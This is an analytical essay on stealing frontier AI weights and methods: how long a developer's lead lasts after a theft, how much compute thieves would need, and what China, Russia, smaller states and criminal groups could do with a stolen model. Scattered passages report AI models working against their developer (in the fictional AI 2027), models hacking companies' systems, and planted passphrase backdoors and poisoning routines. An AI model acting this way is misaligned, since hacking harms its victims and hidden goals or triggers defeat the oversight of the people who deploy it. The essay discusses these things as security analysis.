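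The theft also affects the Americans' safety decisions. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they ask to stop using it. The executives hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. By the story's own numbers, they might have more time than that, since a rival working at half OpenBrain's pace would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain makes in two.

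The writers chose these numbers, so the story is not evidence that a real theft would go the same way. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story. A few months after publication, they pushed back their median date for the key step, a superhuman coder, by a year and a half. However, their starting lag of six months is close to what CAISI and others have since measured.

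### Why an unreleased model is the likelier target

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Oscar Delaney argues that a state that wants to lead has to steal models before their release, because waiting will always leave it behind. Every model spends months inside the company before release, and a company whose model speeds up research has good reason not to sell it to competitors.

That part of the argument is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to a model that the developer never releases. Delaney also writes that if China stole a system that could automate research, it might take the technological lead from the United States, because it has a better energy supply and is readier to build on a large scale. But China is short of chips, and more power stations help only if there are chips to run. The American developer would also still have the same system, so to overtake the developer, China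 would need more compute or a much better way of using what it had.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, expects theft to level the two sides rather than reverse their positions. He assumes that transformative AI arrives soon, before American companies have adequate security, and he expects the chance of theft to change as models improve:

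- Models that make research labour ten times as productive would be easy to steal, but rival states might not yet realise how valuable they were.
- Models better than the top human experts would have somewhat stronger protection, and a state would probably steal them anyway.
- By the time models were far beyond human ability, security would probably be good enough to stop the theft, partly because AI would have helped to build it.

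He thinks that after the first thefts, the two sides would differ mainly in compute, in how quickly they adapted to the stolen model and in how well they used it. He considers compute the most important, because the AI could help with the other two. Export controls would therefore have to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. He would expect American spies to steal models too if a Chinese company were in the lead and kept its models closed.

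Greenblatt's forecast depends on security staying weak for long enough. Rival states are less likely to overlook these models now than when he wrote, because American companies publish figures on the share of their research that AI does.

### How quickly the lead would return

A simple model gives an idea of how long the two sides would stay level. Suppose that both have the same system after the theft and that research speed depends on compute:

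> thief's speed ÷ developer's speed = (thief's compute ÷ developer's compute)^k

The exponent k is below 1 if extra chips bring diminishing returns, for example because experiments run at the same time partly repeat one another. If k is 0.5, speed rises with the square root of compute, and a thief with a fifth of the compute works at about 45 percent of the developer's speed. In a year, the thief makes as much progress as the developer does in 5.4 months, so the developer is 6.6 months ahead. If the thief first needed two months to get the system working, the lead after a year would be 7.5 months.

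| Exponent k | Lead after a year if the thief has a fifth of the compute (months) | Lead after a year if the thief has half the compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.67 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.0 |

Nobody knows the right value for the exponent k. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research, but they call the results inconclusive. Their paper does suggest a way to guess k. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort grows when the company buys 1 percent more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, k would be about 0.67.

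The exponent should rise as AI replaces people, because companies then need chips for labour too. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has half the compute and half the pace, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, although its older model accounts for part of the slower pace. The story also shows why extra researchers don't fully make up for missing chips. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking 50 times as fast as humans, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they lack the compute for more experiments.

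The ratio of compute depends on who pools their chips. OpenAI alone used nearly as much compute at the end of 2025 as all of China had. If Beijing had put every chip in China into one project and stolen a model from OpenAI, the two would have been about equal, and OpenAI would have regained little or no lead. In *AI 2027*, the American government prepares for something like this by planning to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 percent to 50 percent, against 10 percent for DeepCent, which is the five-to-one ratio of the worked example.

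Suppose that without the theft, the thief would have built an equivalent system itself six months later. After a year it would have used that system for only six months, and the developer would be 9.3 months ahead instead of 6.6. The theft therefore cuts the lead by 2.7 months, and in this model the gain is permanent. A stolen chatbot, by contrast, gives the thief no further advantage once its own chatbot is as good.

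The calculation so far assumes a constant research speed, but better models should make research faster. This speedup does not change the lead in months if each side's speed depends only on its compute and on how good its current model is. The thief goes through the same stages as the developer, only more slowly, so after a year it is still where the developer was after 5.4 months.

The difference in capability can be much larger, however. Suppose the stolen model makes research three times as fast as it would be with humans alone. If the developer's pace stays at that rate, its 6.6-month lead equals about 20 months of human research. If the pace also doubles every four months, the same lead equals nearly eight years.

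Progress in algorithms could also reach a limit. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which human researchers would exhaust the possible improvements in five to ten years. AI researchers working 100 times as fast would do so within weeks. The thief could then catch up while the developer stalled, unless further progress depended on chips.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only until compute becomes the limit. Capability then stalls at a level proportional to the square of compute, so a thief with a fifth of the developer's compute would stall at a twenty-fifth of the developer's level, however good its AI researchers were. But past methods may have favoured large clusters only because companies were building them. A thief could set its AI researchers to look for methods that suit small clusters.

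### One theft or many

A thief who can keep stealing does not fall steadily further behind. Its lag has an upper limit:

> longest lag = interval between thefts + absorption time

If a state steals the newest model every three months and takes one month to get each one running, it is never more than four months behind, even if it does no research of its own. If it also does research at 45 percent of the developer's speed, it is never more than 2.7 months behind.

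Repeated theft may be hard, because the victim can detect the first theft and tighten security. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain detects the transfer of Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Dean (2025) estimates that a top-priority government effort would still need about 12 months to protect the weights against the most capable states. That leaves time for several more thefts at three-month intervals, yet in the story none succeeds. A second theft would also gain the thief less. A state only two months behind that needed a month to absorb the new model would gain just one month.

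Algorithmic secrets are easier to keep stealing than weights. According to Dean, a model file takes up about two terabytes, while a valuable part of a month's discoveries could fit in a kilobyte of text. Around 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. In the story, one spy keeps passing them to Beijing until August, six months after the weights are stolen. Such a thief would have the old model and some of the new methods, but it would still need the chips to train a successor.

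### How far AI has automated its own development

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at level 3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

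The change is strikingly fast, but the measurement is rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* calls the index a prototype. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Claude investigated how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to rate its own model. The index also counts who does the work, so it does not show how much faster the research goes.

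About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Under the earlier assumptions about long tasks, running that many copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take about 2,500 H100s, or perhaps 25,000 if the model were ten times as large. China could easily find either number of chips, but it would have far more trouble matching the compute that the agents' experiments use.

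OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

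Neither company's figures show whether AI progress can feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at the evaluation group METR, ask when AI would go on accelerating its own development without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

> return to research × research gained per point of capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

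They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The capability gained from better methods is about 6.5, so making methods 1 percent more efficient adds 0.065 points. The condition then holds if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

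The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in spring 2026, whereas early 2025 models had no clear benefit. Claude gained 16 points over roughly that period, so productivity rose about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would put the true figure below 9 percent. They also say the return per point is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

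The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and research effort still triples, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the engineers' own figure. But if Claude had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may first get better at work a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving less at finding major new ideas. A state that stole such a system might soon have much better programs and mathematics without its economy or armed forces improving as much.

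### When a theft would be decisive

With the models of late 2026, a single theft would probably interrupt the lead only briefly. A Chinese lab already gets help from its own models, so it would gain only the difference between their help and the stolen model's. Suppose its best model is eight points behind on Epoch AI's index, roughly the gap Epoch found for open-weight models. If 16 points quadruple productivity, eight points double it. If 16 points only double it, eight points add about 40 percent. Over the four months the lab might need to catch up by itself, the stolen model would give it the equivalent of 1.6 to four extra months of its own research. The actual gain would be smaller, because those figures describe engineers' work rather than the whole research process and the lab would need time to get the model running.

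A more capable model would be more useful to the thief, but it would also make the developer's advantage in chips more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that under rapid acceleration even a small gap in technical skill could open up a large gap in power. So if AI did speed up its own development, a thief with few chips would match the developer only briefly before falling further behind than ever. The theft could still decide the outcome if the thief used that time to achieve something lasting, or had enough chips to keep pace.

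A theft could also be decisive if the developer slowed down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in September, and that OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked another company. If a developer stopped work on the day of the theft, a thief that carried on would take the lead as soon as it had the stolen system running. A year after a single theft, a developer with five times the thief's compute would be 6.6 months ahead. It could then stop for almost 15 months before the thief, working at 45 percent of the developer's previous speed, caught up.

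## Which states and groups could use what they stole

Apart from China, no likely thief has close to a fifth of a leading American developer's computing power. A state with far fewer chips could not use stolen training methods to reach the frontier, or run a stolen model for millions of people. It could still use the weights for narrower purposes such as hacking, or sell them or give them to an ally. A criminal group could do some of this too. Each thief's gain depends largely on which models it could use without stealing.

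### What a thief could use anyway

A stolen model is worth only its margin over the best alternative:

> gain = what the thief can do with the stolen model − what it can do with the best model it already has

Without a stolen American model, China would use its own best model, which most estimates put four to nine months behind the American frontier. Almost everyone else would use an open-weight model, and the best of those are mostly Chinese. Because Chinese developers publish most of their leading models, Russia or Iran can already use something close to the best that China has. A stolen American model would therefore be about as large an improvement for them as for China. China would still gain more from it because it has more chips to run the model on and more engineers who could build on it.

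Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in private, retrain it and keep using it even if its developer objects. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. After an OpenAI model broke into one company's systems, American models refused so much of the forensic work that the company had to use a Chinese model instead, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). A stolen American model would give its thief the same freedom as an open-weight model, so its only advantage would be higher quality.

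A small advantage in quality can still matter a great deal. CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are, and the same applies to stolen models. If the free model always fails to get into a protected network and the stolen one sometimes succeeds, a five-month lag between them determines whether the attack can work.

Open-weight models may also become a weaker alternative to theft. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If the best open-weight model is five months behind the frontier and nobody releases a better one, it will be 17 months behind a year later. Stealing a frontier model would then gain Russia 17 months instead of five. Mistral and others would probably keep releasing models, so the gap would be smaller,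 but theft would still become more attractive to every country that now relies on Chinese models.

For stolen training methods the comparison is harsher, because the thief has to build something better than it could download. Suppose it steals all of the leader's methods and can apply them at once, so that only its shortage of chips holds it back. If the best open-weight model is six months behind and frontier effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the thief's own model will be better only if

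> leader's training compute ÷ thief's training compute < 15^(6/12) ≈ 3.9

The thief therefore needs at least a quarter of the leader's training compute, or about a seventh if methods improve 9× a year instead of 3×. A state with a hundredth would still be about 20 months behind after stealing all the leader's training methods, and would do better to download a model. So the claim that only a near-peer benefits from theft is strong for training methods.

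It is weaker for post-training methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think even individuals could use to make a public model more capable.

### China

If China had pooled a quarter of the AI chips in the country for a state project at the end of 2025, the project would have had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, nearly 30 percent of what OpenAI used. No other likely thief could assemble that much computing power. Without such pooling, a company like Zhipu would probably have too few chips to get full value from stolen training methods.

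It is harder to say what China's armed forces would do with stolen weights. The best evidence is how they use DeepSeek's models, which are free. Cheung and Lau (2025) found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published their study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, that October. Dozens is not many for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear there. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders, but that Reuters' own search of notices and patents found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's chips.

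A tender shows that an office wanted a tool, but not whether the tool worked. Other accounts give slightly more direct evidence of use. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says the PLA is probably also using them for intelligence work, based on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system. None of these accounts measures whether a Chinese unit became faster or more accurate.

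Some of the claims Chinese military researchers make for DeepSeek are hard to believe. Cheung and Lau cite one paper claiming that the model is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. But DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters each and need a server, so a drone could carry only a much smaller model distilled from them. Cheung and Lau also report a military assessment that describes V3 as the compact alternative to R1, though the two are the same size. More usefully, PLA researchers found that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and defence institutes complained that response times were uneven and tests were too small to be conclusive. Police forces were mostly using DeepSeek to draft documents.

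A model six months more advanced would make little difference to drafting documents, but the PLA wants AI for more than that. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes its interest in systems that analyze huge volumes of public data to inform strategic decisions, and its apparent readiness to use AI for far more surveillance and for deepfakes. Better models might help with the strategic analysis. Surveillance of a whole population probably depends more on the number of chips than on a few months of model improvement. A six-month advantage should help China most in cyber operations against well-protected targets and in AI research, where free models still fall well short.

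### Russia

Russia has capable hackers but very few chips. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the government aims to raise domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) by 2030. That equals about 500 H100 chips if the target refers to the one-byte arithmetic that AI models can use, or about 15,000 if it refers to the high-precision arithmetic of scientific supercomputers. Even the higher figure is under 1 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

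Russia has too little compute to build a frontier model, even with stolen training methods. It isn't trying to build one, according to CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank). Its developers build applications on other countries' open-weight models. But even 500 H100s could hold about 30 copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4, so Russia's intelligence services could use a stolen model for hacking or sorting captured documents.

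The Russian army would probably gain less from such a theft. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (February 2026), which draws on military journals, official media and more than 150 Telegram channels, finds Russian developers adapting models from Alibaba (Qwen), Mistral and Meta for military use on closed networks. It also reports the Russian military's own ratings of how ready its AI is, on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use). Software that recognises images and other signals rates 6 to 9, but text-analysis software, which is what a stolen language model would mostly improve, rates only 1 to 3.

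Russian commanders spend over 55 percent of their planning time on paperwork. Language models could help, and free ones have been available for years, but at the time of the CSIS study the Russian armed forces had no certified text-analysis tool in operational use. CSIS expects civilian engineers to close this gap by informally adapting commercial models. A better model would not have fixed the lack of certification or improved the old state institutes, which CSIS considers poor at modern software.

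Russia can adopt software quickly when soldiers find that it works. Volunteers seem to have developed Glaz/Groza in 2023. The software turns drone footage into artillery coordinates, and by August 2025 it was fairly widespread and had cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. The accounts of DeepSeek in China include no measured military result like this, but Glaz/Groza relied on maps and ballistic tables rather than a frontier model. It also took about two years to spread, by which time a stolen model would be badly out of date.

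Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, make a stronger claim. They cite the February study as evidence that Russian developers are adapting Chinese models for battlefield use in Ukraine, and they call Chinese models and smuggled Chinese chips the backbone of Russia's military AI. The study supports the adaptation but not the backbone, since it lists French and American models alongside the Chinese ones and puts military text analysis at an early experimental stage. As for hardware, CSIS's study of Russian drones found that American companies made more than half of the AI-related components recovered from them, and Chinese companies less than 9 percent. (Those are drone parts, so they don't show whose chips Russia's data centres use.)

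Wildeford and Bearman are more convincing in their broader point that improvements to China's open models also improve what Russia can download. If a Chinese company used stolen American weights or methods to build a better open-weight model, Russia would benefit without taking part in the theft.

### Smaller states

A smaller state might own more AI chips than Russia. If it had 10,000 H100s and stole a model of Mistral's size, it could run about 120,000 long tasks at once, on the assumptions used earlier. That would be plenty for a security service that wants to read intercepted messages or search a rival's software for flaws. But it could do much of the same work with a free model, so the theft would help mainly where the free model isn't good enough.

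The same 10,000 chips could train a model like Mistral Large 4 in about 12 days, if the state had engineers who knew how. Such engineers exist outside the United States and China, at Mistral for example. But a model that required a hundred times as much computation would take more than three years to train, and would be obsolete before it was finished. Stolen training methods would shorten that time, but not enough to keep the model from being obsolete. A state with 10,000 chips would benefit more from a stolen post-training method, which it could use to improve a downloaded model for its own language or weapons.

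There seems to be little public evidence about what states of this size do with the open-weight models they already have, so these are inferences from the number of chips.

### Selling a stolen model or giving it to an ally

A state that can't use what it has stolen may still be able to sell it. Banerjee guesses that a government might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights. He doubts there would be many buyers, because only countries racing towards AGI would be interested, and free models would hold the price down. At the black-market price of $50,000 a chip, $100 million would also buy 2,000 H100s. A state with few chips might reasonably prefer to buy those and run a free model on them.

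An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would fetch more, and China is the obvious buyer. The same is true of training methods, which Russia could steal and trade even if it never trained a large model. So although only a near-peer can use training methods, other states may also have a reason to steal them.

Such a trade would fit existing relationships, though neither source cited here mentions stolen models. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reports that America's adversaries are working more closely together on AI-enabled weapons, for example through partnerships between Chinese manufacturers and Iranian drone units. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* suggests that Russia may pass AI drone technology to China and Iran in exchange for resources and weapons.

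China might also pass stolen weights to Russia. How much Russia gained would depend on what it had to change to use them. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* finds that Russia easily absorbs foreign equipment and production methods, such as Chinese components and the manufacture of Iranian drones, but struggles when help requires it to reorganise its forces. It has had trouble using targeting data from China, partly because of language and training problems. Russia would therefore probably find it easier to give a hacking unit a few servers with a stolen model installed than to use a model to advise commanders across the army.

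China would have good reasons to refuse. Each extra copy would make the theft more likely to be discovered, and China couldn't take the file back if relations worsened.

### Non-state groups and Khanna's warning

In the letters that Alper reported, Ro Khanna warned that a hostile non-state actor who stole an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity. A successful criminal gang could afford to buy or rent the 16 H100s needed to run one copy of a Mistral-sized model, so running the model would not be the main obstacle.

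A criminal gang hardly needs to steal a model to commit ordinary crimes. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days of each other. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone could have obtained both the tool and the model. The break-ins are also some of the most direct evidence that having a good model gives a small group real capability, though they don't show how much of the work the AI did or whether a skilled attacker would have succeeded without it.

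For a small group to endanger all of humanity, as Khanna warns, the stolen model would have to help with something far worse than bank hacking, such as making a biological weapon, and free models would have to be unable to do the same. The group would also need a laboratory, materials and people with practical skill to make such a weapon, none of which come with the weights. A hacking attack on power stations or hospitals needs less equipment, so a small group could more plausibly carry one out, but it would not threaten everyone on earth.

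Even if a model were that dangerous, preventing its theft would only delay the danger. If open-weight models follow the frontier by four to seven months, the same group could download a comparable model within the year, unless open developers withheld such models or found safeguards that users couldn't remove. The delay would still give governments some time to prepare.

The worst case is probably a thief who publishes the weights. Banerjee thinks activists who believe in open source might do this, while a state would avoid it because public knowledge of the theft would hurt it diplomatically. Publication would also give the model to all the state's rivals. If someone did publish a withheld model, thousands of groups would get it at once, most of which could never have stolen it. Khanna's warning therefore holds for a model with catastrophic abilities that nobody can yet download, but it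 is much too strong for advanced weights in general.

### From a good model to national power

A country can have an excellent model and get little from it. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* found that a lack of computing infrastructure and energy in many parts of China was holding back AI in public services, even though DeepSeek's model was free. The same shortage would limit the use of stolen weights. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Beijing's main aim is to put AI to work across the economy rather than to reach AGI (Chan 2026). If he is right, China has more to gain from removing such obstacles than from having a model that is a few months more advanced.

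The United States has trouble with adoption too. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that institutions, not technology, hold back American military AI. Even so, Wildeford and Bearman mention reports that the American armed forces used Claude to support the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later strikes on Iran, through a targeting system that the company Palantir had already built. Someone who stole Claude's weights would not get that system or the staff who had learned to work with it.

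The thief also wouldn't get data about its own forces. Since 2025 Russia has been building a database of drone footage, strike results and the performance of individual pilots, which it uses to train AI for drones. No American lab has a comparable database. A stolen model might help Russian engineers sort the footage, but they would have to supply the footage themselves.

Companies face a different problem, because they would have to hide that they were using a stolen model. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then enter the passphrase into a suspicious product to check whether it runs on a stolen copy. A company could avoid this test by using the stolen model privately, or by training its own model on the stolen model's answers. Chinese companies selling abroad already have cheap models that customers like, so they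 would be risking sanctions for a modest improvement.

A developer could plant a harmful response in a model the same way it could plant a secret passphrase, which gives a military reason to distrust stolen weights. Lohn told the congressional commission that the leaked Claude Code contained a routine meant to poison models that tried to copy the product. Lohn also cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told the work was for Tibetans or Uighurs.

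Russia has already had this problem with a simpler program. Its troops relied on AlpineQuest, a hiking app, to mark targets and artillery positions. In early 2025 a doctored version circulated through unofficial channels and secretly sent out soldiers' locations, contacts and files. Engineers can inspect an app's code, but they have no reliable way to find a hidden instruction among a model's trillion weights. A model on an isolated network, however, could not send data out.

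The risk of a planted fault matters more for some uses than others. A hacking unit can tolerate a model that sometimes fails, because it can check whether the attack worked and try again. A general who lets a model choose targets might not discover a planted fault until the war for which its makers intended it. A state that steals American models is therefore likely to distrust them too much to use them where they would most directly affect the military balance, at least until it has tested them for a long time, and by then its own models will have caught up.

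The table shows which input each thief would probably run short of first. "Narrow use" means work such as hacking or sorting intelligence, which needs only a few copies of the model.

| Thief | Weights, narrow use | Weights, mass use or AI research | Training methods | Post-training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Trust in an American model | Chips | Chips for the largest training runs | Time, before its own developers find the same methods |
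| Russia | Approved tools and units ready to use them | Chips | Chips | AI engineers |
| Smaller state with some compute | Skilled operators | Chips | Chips | AI engineers |
| Non-state group | Skilled operators, plus materials for any physical weapon | Chips and money | Chips and money | AI engineers |
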